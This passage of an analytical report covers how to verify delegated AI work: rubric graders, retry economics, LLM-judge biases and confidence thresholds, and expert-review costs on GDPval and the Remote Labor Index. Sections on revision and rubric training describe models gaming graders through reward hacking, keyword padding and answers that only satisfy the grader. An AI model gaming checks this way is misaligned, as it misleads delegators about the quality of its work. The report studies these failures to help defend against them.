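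A criterion can be checkable and still allow very different answers. The example rubric says that the terminal growth rate, the rate at which cash flow grows after the forecast ends, must not exceed long-term GDP growth. If GDP growth is 4% and the discount rate (r) is 8%, terminal growth rates (g) of 2% and 3.5% both pass. Under the usual formula, (1 + g) / (r − g), the value of the later years is 17 times the final forecast year's cash flow at 2% growth and 23 times at 3.5%, about 35% more. The rubric also doesn't check whether the spreadsheet discounts the cash flows correctly, so a spreadsheet with a wrong formula could meet all 12 criteria.

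### Anthropic's measured gains

Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that Outcomes raised task success in testing by up to 10 percentage points over a standard prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. On internal benchmarks, success improved by 8.4% for Word documents and 10.1% for PowerPoint files.

The announcement omits the number of tasks, the models, the success rates before and after, the extra cost, and who or what judged success. "Up to" refers to the largest gain, not the average. The 8.4% could be percentage points or a relative change, so a success rate of 60% would rise to either 68.4% or about 65%. An earlier launch post, Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents*, credited a gain of up to 10 points to the service as a whole, in tests of structured file generation, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the grader. The missing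 detail about judging matters most, because a worker that receives feedback on a rubric should do better on that rubric even if the document is no more useful.

Anthropic charges its normal token prices plus $0.08 per hour of running time. The 13-minute run would have cost less than two cents in running time, so almost all of the expense was tokens for three drafts and three rounds of grading. Rajasekaran's full system cost over 20 times as much as a single agent asked to build the same game-making program. Grading was only part of the extra cost, because a planning agent had also expanded the request into 16 features. The full system's game responded to the controls, unlike the single agent's. When a stronger model came out, he found that the grader was unnecessary for tasks the worker could already do reliably but still helped with harder ones.

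### How often checks were missing or wrong

Before graders became a standard feature, developers of multi-agent systems often left the checking to one of the agents. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classified the failures in 1,642 recorded runs of seven such systems. It attributed 8.2% of the failures to missing or incomplete checks, 9.1% to incorrect checks and 6.2% to the system stopping too early.

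Missing and faulty checks therefore made up 17.3% of the observed failures. One run can contain several failures, so the share of runs affected may be different. The figure also doesn't show how many runs better checks would have saved, because a check can only expose a fault from another step, which the system must then repair. Several of the existing verifiers were superficial. When the researchers added a check against the task's overall goal, success rose by 15.6%. The systems ran on models that are now old, so the proportions may be different today.

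### What repeated attempts do

In the first section's example, 60% of results were good and the verifier passed 90% of good ones and 30% of bad ones, so a single attempt passed with probability s = 0.66. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts passes is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. For three attempts, this is 1 − 0.34³, or about 96%. Out of 1,000 tasks, the delegator now accepts 961 results instead of 660. About 18% of accepted results are still bad, because the verifier has the same error rates on every attempt, so the number of bad results accepted rises from 120 to 175.

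Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that, in general, the chance of ending up with a good result is the chance that at least one attempt passes multiplied by the fraction of passing attempts that are good. In this example, it can never exceed 82%, however many attempts the delegator pays for.

Real attempts at the same task are not independent, since some tasks are harder than others. In Iyengar's example, a small Llama model solved problems from a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten tries would have produced at least one right answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

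Uneven difficulty also makes the accepted work worse. Suppose the worker succeeds on 90% of attempts at easy tasks and 30% at hard ones, with 500 of each. The average is still 60%, and one attempt gives the same 660 acceptances as before. Three attempts give about 928 acceptances, but 22% of them are now bad. Of the results accepted on the third attempt, 38% are bad, because most of the tasks left by then are hard.

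At some point another attempt does more harm than good. In this example, the second attempt adds 135 good results and 57 bad ones, and the third adds 47 good and 29 bad. If a bad result does twice as much harm as a good one does good, the second attempt is worth making and the third isn't. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found that on simple programming problems, after counting the harm from accepting faulty code, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free.

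Using a new grader in each round does not remove the problem. When Iyengar examined wrong answers to MATH-500, a third of them got past at least six of eight model judges.

### Why revision can do better or worse

The calculation so far treats every attempt as a fresh start, but in Outcomes the worker learns why the grader rejected the last draft. Of the 340 drafts rejected in the first round of the original example, 280 are bad and 60 are good. If the worker uses the feedback to fix the real faults, a larger share of the second drafts will be good than of the first. Bad drafts become more likely to pass without getting any better if the worker changes only what the grader noticed.

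The table compares three possibilities after a second round. In the middle row, revision turns 80% of the bad drafts into good ones, and the grader's error rates stay the same. In the last row, revision fixes none of the bad drafts, but the grader now passes 90% of them and 90% of the good ones.

| Second draft | Accepted out of 1,000 | Bad results accepted | Bad share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh, independent attempt | 884 | 161 | 18% |
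| Revision that repairs real faults | 932 | 137 | 15% |
| Revision that only satisfies the grader | 966 | 372 | 39% |

The worst outcome has the highest acceptance rate, so a delegator who sees only how often runs end as "satisfied" could easily mistake it for the best.

There is good evidence that models can act on specific feedback. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities, with an average of ten checklist items per problem. Models that had to find their own mistakes barely improved over five rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best, gained 1.8 points to reach 31.3%. When models were told which items they had missed, most of the large ones scored above 90%, and Claude Opus 4.1 rose by 79.7 points to 98.4%.

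However, the checklist that supplied the feedback also determined the score. Many of its items came from a reference answer, so the feedback often revealed part of the solution. The experiment shows that models can do what a checklist requires once they know what is on it, but not that the answers improved in ways the checklist left out.

More rounds do not always improve the work either. *Refine-n-Judge* (2025) compared repeated revision alone with revision that a model judge stopped when quality fell. Quality improved inconsistently without the judge, and the version with the judge won up to 72.5% of comparisons. Rajasekaran often preferred a design from the middle of a run to the last one. Keeping the earlier drafts may therefore be worthwhile when a run reaches the maximum.

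### Learning the rubric instead of the task

The clearest evidence on both possibilities comes from reinforcement learning, which changes a model's parameters so that it produces more outputs that score well. A worker's parameters stay fixed in Outcomes, and it gets at most 20 rounds, so training on a rubric probably has stronger effects than a single run.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. They compared it with models trained on a single overall score from 1 to 10. Training on rubrics improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and by up to 7% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The GPQA Diamond gain is smaller but more convincing, because multiple-choice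 questions have known answers and a model cannot score well on them by covering more points. Rubrics written for each question worked better than one generic rubric for all of them.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a similar model using either GPT-4o-mini, a weak grader, or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Three more capable models then reviewed the criteria that the grader had newly counted as met. On medical questions, the share that all three reviewers rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one.

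The most common error was to pass a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one. Several criteria in Anthropic's financial rubric could lead to this error, such as the one requiring a source or justification for three inputs to the discount rate. Splitting it into three criteria would make a missing source harder to overlook.

A better grader did not solve the whole problem, because the rubrics left things out. When Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three reviewers to compare medical answers using the rubric, the reviewers preferred the model trained with the stronger grader on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the original, untrained model on 78.4%. They found the trained model's answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to what an answer should contain, and under 9% to qualities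 such as factual correctness and the absence of unwanted material, so training rewarded long answers that mentioned everything on the list.

These reviewers were also models and could share blind spots, and each training set-up ran only once. But it is easy to reproduce the imbalance by accident, because listing what a document should include is simpler than listing every way it could be wrong. Most of the criteria in Anthropic's financial rubric also describe what to include.

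The same thing can happen without any training. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a loop in which one model repeatedly rewrote another's instructions to raise its scores from a judge. The judge gave higher scores to explanations containing certain keywords, so the first model changed the instructions to make every explanation begin with a standard paragraph full of them. The scores rose, although the added paragraph was meaningless. In Rajasekaran's experiments, a criterion that called for "museum quality" made the website designs look more alike.

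Delegators can also over-fit the grader by adjusting its instructions until its grades match their own on a few familiar examples. The researchers in the keyword study tuned a judge on 15 code directories until it matched human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 repositories, it matched them 51.9% of the time.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step so that the model cannot rely on a fixed template. For a single job, a delegator could keep a few criteria out of the grading and revision loop and apply them once, after the work has passed the others. In the charging brief, one of these might have been that every quotation contains the figure it supports. If the work fails several of the withheld criteria, the revisions probably raised its score more than they improved its quality.

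## Setting an error limit for an automated judge

A model judge is itself a service, so a delegator can set an error limit for it, such as allowing at most 10% of its verdicts to differ from a careful person's. Whether a limit is realistic depends on how often current judges make mistakes and which kinds of answers they misjudge.

### Errors measured in recent judges

A common way to test a judge is to show it two answers to the same question, change something that shouldn't matter, and count how often the verdict changes. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) ran twelve such tests on two older language models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and five language models from 2026. They also tested eight decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Judges sometimes change their verdicts even when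 they receive the same prompt twice, so the researchers subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on repetition from the share that changed in each test.

Swapping the order of the answers changed 37 and 21 of every 100 verdicts for the two older models, but at most 6 for the 2026 models. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers, whereas all five newer models tended to choose the better answer less often once it was padded. Some of that may be reasonable, since padding makes an answer less clear.

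Emotional language and invented citations still swayed both kinds of judge. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone lowered a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Both answers in this test were correct and differed only in clarity, so some rewrites may have made the better answer worse. The two kinds of judge also tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95, so a second judge adds limited independent evidence.

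Judges also tend to favour their own work. In *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a benchmark for judges that handle images as well as text, judges scored answers from three models and tended to rate their own higher. Length also swayed them more easily than order did. A higher score for one's own answers doesn't prove bias, because those answers may be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points to research that separates the two explanations using tasks with checkable answers. Either way, a judge from another model family is the safer choice, as the results from Lu, Teehan and colleagues also suggest.

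*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on confident but empty answers. It compares Jev, an inexpensive decision model, with much more expensive judges such as GPT-6. When two answers shared a style, Jev picked the better one 85.4% of the time, but only 76.6% when the worse answer was written more elaborately. GPT-6's accuracy barely changed, from 91.8% to 90.1%.

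In another of their tests, judges had to decide whether each of 200 general responses contained invented information, with no source to check it against. Jev, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 agreed with the human labels on 53.5% to 56% of the responses, little better than tossing a coin, but their average confidence was 91% to 96%. When the same judges checked summaries against a source document, they agreed with about 69% of the human labels. Asking a judge to grade a market memo without supplying sources is similar to the first test.

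### Why one agreement rate is not enough

Two judges can agree with people about equally often but make opposite mistakes, so a target should limit false acceptances separately from overall agreement. In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed financial models, a DeepSeek judge agreed with a human grader on 91.4% of answers and Claude Sonnet 5 on 90.0%. DeepSeek tended to reject answers that the grader accepted, while Claude tended to accept answers that the grader rejected. A delegator who mainly fears paying for bad work would prefer DeepSeek.

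*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) set two limits for judges that labelled agents' statements as lies. A judge needed a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of at least 0.70, and people could reject at most 15% of its lie labels. Only GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 met both limits. However, each of the two test sets contained only 30 items. If a judge labelled 15 items as lies and people rejected one of those labels, the observed error rate would be 6.7%, but the true rate could be as high as 28% at 95% confidence.

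### Letting the judge decline to decide

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a method that accounts for this uncertainty. The judge compares two answers, predicts which one people would prefer, and estimates its confidence, c, between 0 and 1. If c is at least a threshold λ, the method accepts the verdict. Otherwise the case goes to a stronger judge with its own threshold. If no judge is confident enough, the method gives no verdict and a person has to decide.

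Models tend to overstate their confidence, so Jung and colleagues estimate the judge's confidence by having it simulate several people. They show the judge a few of one person's past choices, ask it to predict that person's verdict on the new case, and repeat this for up to five people. The confidence is the average probability of the favoured answer, which is low if the simulated people disagree. With GPT-4 as the judge, this halved the average gap between confidence and actual agreement.

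The threshold comes from a sample of cases that people have already labelled. For each candidate threshold, the delegator counts the verdicts the judge would have given, n, and the number that differ from the human label, k. The observed rate k/n could be low by luck, so the delegator calculates an upper bound, the disagreement rate R for which

P(Bin(n, R) ≤ k) = δ.

Here Bin(n, R) is the number of disagreements in n independent cases with rate R, and δ is a small probability such as 5%. With δ at 5%, if the true rate were above the bound, a sample with this few disagreements would occur less than 5% of the time. The delegator starts with the strictest threshold, lowers it step by step, and keeps the last threshold before the bound exceeds the limit α.

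Jung and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen threshold λ̂ satisfies

P(verdict = human label | c ≥ λ̂) ≥ 1 − α.

The statement contains two probabilities. "With probability at least 1 − δ" refers to the random draw of the labelled sample. If many delegators each drew their own sample and followed the procedure with δ = 5%, at least 95% of them would get a threshold that meets the limit. A delegator who has already drawn a sample cannot tell whether their threshold is one of those that miss it. The probability in the formula refers to a new case drawn at random from the same source as the sample. The guarantee doesn't apply to each type of case separately, so a low error rate on easy cases can offset a high one on hard cases.

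### The original experiments

Jung and colleagues tested the method with three judges, from weakest to strongest: Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo. They used 500 labelled cases to set the thresholds, chose δ = 10%, and repeated each experiment with 1,000 random splits of the data. The table shows the results for summaries of online posts, with a target of 90% agreement.

| Method | Cases judged | Runs that met the target |
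|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 judges if its confidence is at least 90% | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, threshold based on the observed rate | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Three judges, thresholds based on the upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The last two methods judged almost the same share of cases, but the one with the upper bound met the target nearly twice as often. It left 44.3% of the cases without a verdict. In a separate check on chatbot conversations, people also disagreed with each other more often on declined cases.

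On those conversations, GPT-4 alone agreed with people about 78% of the time. The three judges met a target of 85% agreement in 91.0% of runs and judged 63.2% of the cases. They simulated five people for every case, which cost 2.85 times as much as asking GPT-4 once. Simulating one person cost 0.66 times as much as asking GPT-4 once and still judged 60.9% of the cases, so the extra simulations added few judged cases for their price.

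### An example with 400 labelled results

The same calculation works for a judge that passes or fails single results. Suppose a delegator has a person label 400 results and wants at most 10% of the judge's verdicts to differ from the person's, with δ = 5%. The delegator fixes the list of thresholds in advance and gets the following counts.

| Minimum confidence | Verdicts given | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound |
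|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 120 | 3 | 2.5% | 6.3% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 9 | 4.5% | 7.7% |
| 0.80 | 280 | 19 | 6.8% | 9.8% |
| 0.70 | 340 | 31 | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| None | 400 | 60 | 15.0% | 18.3% |

The delegator chooses 0.80 because at 0.70 the bound is no longer below 10%, even though the observed rate still is. Much tighter limits need much larger samples. For a 1% limit, the judge would have to give at least 299 verdicts with no disagreements.

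Out of 10,000 new results, the judge would decide about 7,000 and people would decide the other 3,000. If the judge costs $0.20 per result and a person costs $10, running the judge on all 10,000 costs $2,000 and the human checks cost $30,000. The total is $32,000, compared with $100,000 for having people check everything. Labelling the sample adds a one-time cost of $4,000. The observed rate suggests about 475 disagreements among the judge's 7,000 verdicts, which is below the limit of 700.

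Adding a stronger judge at $1 per result brings only a limited saving. Jung and colleagues divide δ among the judges, so each now gets 2.5%. This raises the first judge's bound at a threshold of 0.80 to 10.4%, so the delegator has to use 0.90 instead. If the stronger judge is confident about 110 of the 200 remaining labelled results and disagrees with the labels on four of them, its bound is 9.1%. People then decide 2,250 of the 10,000 results, and the total falls only to $29,500.

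The judge has to escalate some cases here. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) points out that a system whose overall error rate exceeds the limit can meet it only by declining enough cases. With an error rate μ and a limit α, a judge would have to decline a share (μ − α)/(1 − α) even if its confidence perfectly separated right from wrong verdicts. That share is 5.6% in this example. The judge declines 30% because its confidence is only a rough guide to which verdicts are right.

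The limit also combines false acceptances and false rejections. Suppose the judge passed 160 of the 280 results it decided, and all 19 disagreements were bad results it had passed. Then 11.9% of its passes were bad, with an upper bound of 17%, although its verdicts as a whole meet the 10% limit. A delegator who pays for every pass should repeat the calculation using only the passes.

### Later tests of the guarantee

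*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer judges, again with 500 labelled cases, δ = 10% and a target of 85% agreement. At least 90% of runs should have met the target. The table compares the original confidence estimate with one that Jin and colleagues trained on about 3,000 additional examples from each dataset.

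| Dataset | Original estimate | Trained estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (instructions) | 90.8% | 94.8% |
| Chatbot Arena (conversations) | 90.2% | 92.7% |
| TL;DR (summaries) | 73.6% | 79.2% |
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and safety) | 46.9% | 51.6% |

Jin and colleagues attribute the shortfall to cases where higher confidence did not mean better agreement, but that can't be the whole explanation. If the search follows a fixed order and stops at the first failure, it can choose a bad threshold only if the first bad one it reaches passes by chance, which happens with probability at most δ. A poor confidence estimate should therefore make the judge decline more cases without breaking the guarantee. Chance variation in the test data could push some runs below 85%, but probably not more than half of them. A careful delegator would check the chosen threshold on labelled cases not used to choose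 it.

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, accept more verdicts in exchange for a weaker guarantee. Their judge sees each pair of answers in both orders and averages the two probabilities, so a preference for the first position lowers its confidence. A threshold is acceptable if

k − αn ≤ −1.

In the example with 400 results, the threshold of 0.70 gives 31 − 34 = −3 and passes, so people would decide only 1,500 of the 10,000 cases. The limit now holds on average over all the labelled samples a delegator might have drawn. With a 10% limit, the measured error averaged between 9.7% and 9.9%, so a delegator with an unlucky sample could easily exceed the limit.

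Li and colleagues tested escalation with current models, using Jev to decide the cases it was confident about and GPT-6 to decide the rest. Their rule limits how much less accurate the combination may be than GPT-6 alone, rather than how often it disagrees with people. On 1,610 pairs of answers, Jev passed 31.5% of cases to GPT-6. The combination was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much. In a live test on 570 harder pairs, with thresholds based on 100 labelled pairs for each of two workloads, the combination and GPT-6 alone both scored 90.2%. Jev passed 74% of these cases to GPT-6, so the combination saved only about a quarter of GPT-6's fee.

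The same researchers simulated how often a threshold would reduce accuracy by more than two points. This happened in 40–50% of draws when they relied on the observed rate, and in about 5% when they used a confidence bound with about 100 labels.

### Agreement with people is not correctness

Under the guarantee, the human label counts as correct by definition. If good writing leads reviewers to approve a wrong report, a judge that also approves it counts as accurate. Labels can also be mistaken. Li and colleagues had a person re-examine 26 factual-benchmark answers that both Jev and GPT-6 had apparently misjudged, and in 24 cases the evidence did not support the benchmark's label.

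*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses judges to assess correctness instead of preferences. The judges assess whether an answer to a factual question is right without seeing the reference answer. If a judge's confidence is low, it searches the web and assesses the answer again. If its confidence is still low, it gives no verdict. Average error stayed within the limit in all 32 combinations of question set, answering model and judge.

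The judges decided few cases when the error limit was strict. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, they decided at most 2% of cases with a 5% limit and between 14% and 86% with a 20% limit. The bound holds only for thresholds fixed in advance, but the main procedure tries many pairs of thresholds and keeps the best, so the researchers also report a stricter version that corrects for this. The correctness labels also contain errors, because a small language model assigned them by comparing each answer with the reference.

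### When the work or the worker changes

A threshold is valid only for cases like those in the labelled sample. Li and colleagues chose one threshold from 64 ordinary pairs and 32 difficult ones, with GPT-5.6 as the stronger judge. On new pairs, the combined judges scored 0.8 points higher than GPT-5.6 alone on the ordinary tasks but 4.8 points lower on the difficult ones. If a delegator's work becomes harder, the error rate could exceed the limit even if the judge stays the same, so separate thresholds for different kinds of task are safer.

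Milder changes did less harm. When Jung and colleagues set thresholds on answers from some chatbots and tested them on answers from others, more than 90% of runs still met the target. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches after three months. Many of the pages had changed, but the average error stayed within the limit.

Workers that learn to produce what the judge scores highly are a more serious problem, because selective judging depends on the judge having low confidence when it is wrong. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, irrelevant changes reversed 30% of the verdicts that decision models had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. However, adding an emotional tone or invented citations to the better answer reversed even confident verdicts. Some changes also moved the probability without reversing the verdict, which matters if a developer uses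 that probability as a reward in training.

If an updated worker writes every report in a way that makes the judge confident, the judge might decide 90% of cases instead of 70%, while the disagreement rate among its verdicts rises from 7% to 20%. The delegator would notice only that fewer cases need a person to decide them.

To detect this problem, the delegator could pay $1,000 per batch for a person to recheck 100 randomly chosen confident verdicts, and stop relying on the judge if the person disagrees with 16 or more. This would catch a rise in the true disagreement rate to 20% about 87% of the time, and would cause a false alarm at most 4% of the time if the rate was still within 10%.

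Until the delegator has set a new threshold, the judge can still do less risky work. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) argues that the damage a weak judge does depends on how much authority it has. A judge that agrees with people 60% of the time is harmless if it only breaks ties between answers that other checks have accepted, but dangerous if it can overrule a correct consensus.

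## Office work graded by experts, and the cost of review

The error limits in the previous section assume that the human reviewer's verdict is correct. For office work, the reviewer has to be a professional who reads the whole document or spreadsheet, which can cost far more than running the model. GDPval, a benchmark OpenAI released in 2025, relies on such reviews. OpenAI also recorded how long they took, which makes it possible to calculate when delegating a task to a model saves money after including the cost of review.

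### How professionals wrote and graded the tasks

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) covers 44 occupations, from software developers to real estate brokers, in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a professional's deliverable. At least three people reviewed each task before OpenAI used it. One task, which Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reproduces, is to make a one-page stage plan for a touring band, showing every microphone and monitor speaker, with numbered inputs and outputs.

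For the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, experts in each task's occupation read the request and its files, then ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model attempted each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. The experts may have recognised some of the models despite the missing labels, since Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

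The best model in the original results, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with the professionals. It did particularly well on layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly.

Experts can compare a deliverable with a professional's without a known answer, but the comparison shows only which is better, not whether either is usable. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore asked other experts to regrade a sample of the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including 3% that were "catastrophic", a rating for work such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. In 23%, the new grader preferred the model's version. In the remaining cases, almost half of the total, the work was usable but weaker than the professional's.

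### How often the graders agreed

Agreement between two experts who graded the same deliverable averaged 71%. A model scores 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and agreement is 1 minus the difference between the two graders' scores. A grader who called every comparison a tie would reach at least 50%, so 71% is weaker agreement than it sounds.

OpenAI also trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time. Calling every comparison a tie would earn 50%, and the grader's margin above that was about three-quarters of a second expert's. It did worse on the output of OpenAI's stronger models, which fits the tendency of AI judges to favour their own work. It also could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, some of which required internet access or a programming language other than Python. Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider it a full substitute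 for experts.

### Scores since 2025

By April 2026, OpenAI was reporting that GPT-5.5 had won or tied 84.9% of its comparisons, a record at the time according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Claude Opus 4.7 had won or tied 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3%. Epoch AI notes that the public leaderboard also gives a separate win rate, which excludes ties. A model that tied with the professional every time would have a win-or-tie rate of 100% but a win rate of zero.

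The newest models seem to have no official GDPval score. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for a model released in September, does not list one. Artificial Analysis runs the public GDPval tasks itself and ranks models by Elo, a rating calculated from pairwise comparisons. In late November, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866 points, but the next two models were within ten points of it and the margins of error were about 26. If the scale works like ordinary Elo, Claude Opus 5.5 would win about 82% of comparisons with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose rating is set at 1,600, but the ratings do not show how often Claude Opus 5.5 would beat a professional.

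### The break-even point

Suppose one AI attempt costs M, an expert's review costs R and doing the task by hand costs H. If a share w of attempts is acceptable, a delegator who tries the model once and does any rejected work by hand pays an average of

M + R + (1 − w)H.

This is less than H if M + R < wH, so the break-even point is

w = (M + R)/H.

The delegator pays for the attempt and the review every time, but avoids the cost of human work only when the attempt is acceptable.

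In GDPval, a task took a professional an average of 404 minutes and cost $361 at median wages. A review took 109 minutes and cost $86. The paper's ratios imply that a GPT-5 attempt took about 4.5 minutes and cost about $0.76. The break-even point is therefore 24% in money and 28% in time. The review accounts for almost all of both figures.

The table shows the expected cost per task, calculated from the same averages. Patwardhan and colleagues count an attempt as acceptable if an expert prefers it to the professional's deliverable.

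| Model | Acceptable attempts | One attempt, then by hand | Retrying until one is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | $402 | $689 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | $342 | $297 |
| o3 | 35.2% | $321 | $246 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | $307 | $222 |

GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper than a professional before review and repairs, but only 1.18 times cheaper after them. With review and repairs included, using GPT-4o cost more than doing the work by hand.

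The standard for accepting work matters as much as the choice of model. If the second-round grades are typical of all the work on which GPT-5 lost, about 71% of that work was usable or better. A delegator whose standard was usable work would accept about 82% of all GPT-5's attempts and pay $151 per task.

Repairing a draft may also cost less than starting again. If a repair costs F, the average cost becomes M + R + (1 − w)F. With the GPT-5 figures, the delegator saves money even if every draft needs a repair, as long as F is below $274 ($361 − $87).

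The formula leaves out other costs, such as the time spent writing the request. GDPval's requests are unusually complete, and GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to an average of 42% of their original length. If writing a complete request took the delegator an extra hour, at the $47 an hour implied by the review figures, the break-even point would rise from 24% to 37%. A real review could also take less than the graders' 109 minutes, because the delegator reads one deliverable instead of two, or more, because the delegator has no professional's version to compare it with.

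### Trying more than once

If the delegator allows up to n attempts before doing the task by hand, and attempts are independent, the expected number of attempts is 1 + (1 − w) + … + (1 − w)ⁿ⁻¹, or (1 − (1 − w)ⁿ)/w. The expected cost is

(M + R)(1 − (1 − w)ⁿ)/w + (1 − w)ⁿH.

Subtracting H gives

(1 − (1 − w)ⁿ) × ((M + R)/w − H).

The first factor is always positive, so the sign depends only on the second, and the break-even point is the same for any number of attempts. Each extra attempt lowers the expected cost above that point and raises it below. As n grows, the cost approaches (M + R)/w, which gives the last column of the table.

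Real tasks differ in difficulty, which makes retrying less attractive. Suppose GPT-5's 39% came from succeeding on 68% of attempts at half the tasks and 10% at the other half. One attempt would still cost $307 per task on average. Allowing two would lower the average only to $304, and allowing three would raise it to $317, because the delegator would keep paying $86 to review poor drafts of the hard tasks. A delegator who could tell the two halves apart would do the hard tasks by hand and retry the easy ones, at an average of $244. Task length might help separate them, since models did best on GDPval tasks of under two hours.

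Patwardhan and colleagues point out that their formula may understate the benefit of retrying, because an expert can correct the request after each failure and gets faster at reviewing the same task.

### When the reviewer makes mistakes

The calculation so far assumes that the expert is always right, but when two experts disagree, at least one is wrong. Suppose every comparison has a correct answer and each expert independently misses it with probability e. They agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², which is 71% if e is about 18%. This estimate is rough because it ignores ties and counts differences of taste as mistakes.

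Using the earlier notation, let p be the share of good results, a the chance that a good one passes and b the chance that a bad one passes. The share that passes is s = pa + (1 − p)b. If accepting a bad result causes a loss L, the expected cost is

M + R + (1 − s)H + (1 − p)bL.

With p = 39%, a = 82% and b = 18%, the expert accepts 320 of the 390 good results in every 1,000, and 110 of the 610 bad ones. About a quarter of the accepted work is therefore bad. The delegator pays $293 per task before losses, less than the $307 with a perfect reviewer, because more drafts pass. Losses from accepting bad work add an average of 0.11L per task. If each bad result accepted costs more than about $620, or 1.7 times the price of the human work, the delegator would save money by having a professional do every task, assuming that professionals always do it well.

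Rare catastrophes can matter more than the average bad result. If 3% of GPT-5's failures are catastrophic and the expert misses 18% of those, the expert accepts a catastrophic result in about one task in 300. Even if no other mistake cost anything, the savings would disappear if each accepted catastrophe cost about $21,000. Patwardhan and colleagues leave such losses out of their estimates but acknowledge that catastrophic mistakes can be disproportionately expensive in some fields.

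### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests larger jobs. The index contains 240 projects, mostly bought from freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. Each includes the client's brief, the input files and the professional's deliverable. On average, the projects took professionals 28.9 hours and cost $633, though the median cost was $200.

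Three evaluators compare the AI's deliverable with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as satisfying the brief at least as well. Mazeika and colleagues had first tried detailed rubrics but found that a design could meet every criterion and still fall short of professional standards.

The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but they could have reached about that rate by chance because so few projects succeeded. The best agent in the first results, Manus, succeeded on only 2.5% of projects, and two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. Many of the failures were obvious, such as an eight-second video in place of an eight-minute one, and Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the work becomes harder to fault. The evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each deliverable.

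In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported success rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. With 240 projects, Claude Fable 5's rate on similar work could plausibly be from 12% to 21%. Better models explain only part of the rise. The new agents could also operate professional software and worked with a critic, a second agent that inspected each deliverable and sent it back for revision. Their spending limits were higher too, at $150 per project for Claude Fable 5 and $50 for the others, compared with $30 in the original tests, according to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

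The cost of an attempt is no longer negligible here. At $47 an hour, an 11-minute review costs about $9. If Claude Fable 5 used its whole budget, it would need a success rate of ($150 + $9)/$633, or 25%, to break even on an average-priced project, and its actual rate is well below that. For Claude Opus 4.8, the break-even rate would be about 9%, close to its actual 8.3%. Most attempts probably cost less than the limit, but a client without a professional's version for comparison would need longer to review them.

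### Why GPT-5.5 scores 85% on one benchmark and 6% on the other

Both benchmarks compare a model's work with a professional's, but they differ in almost everything else.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
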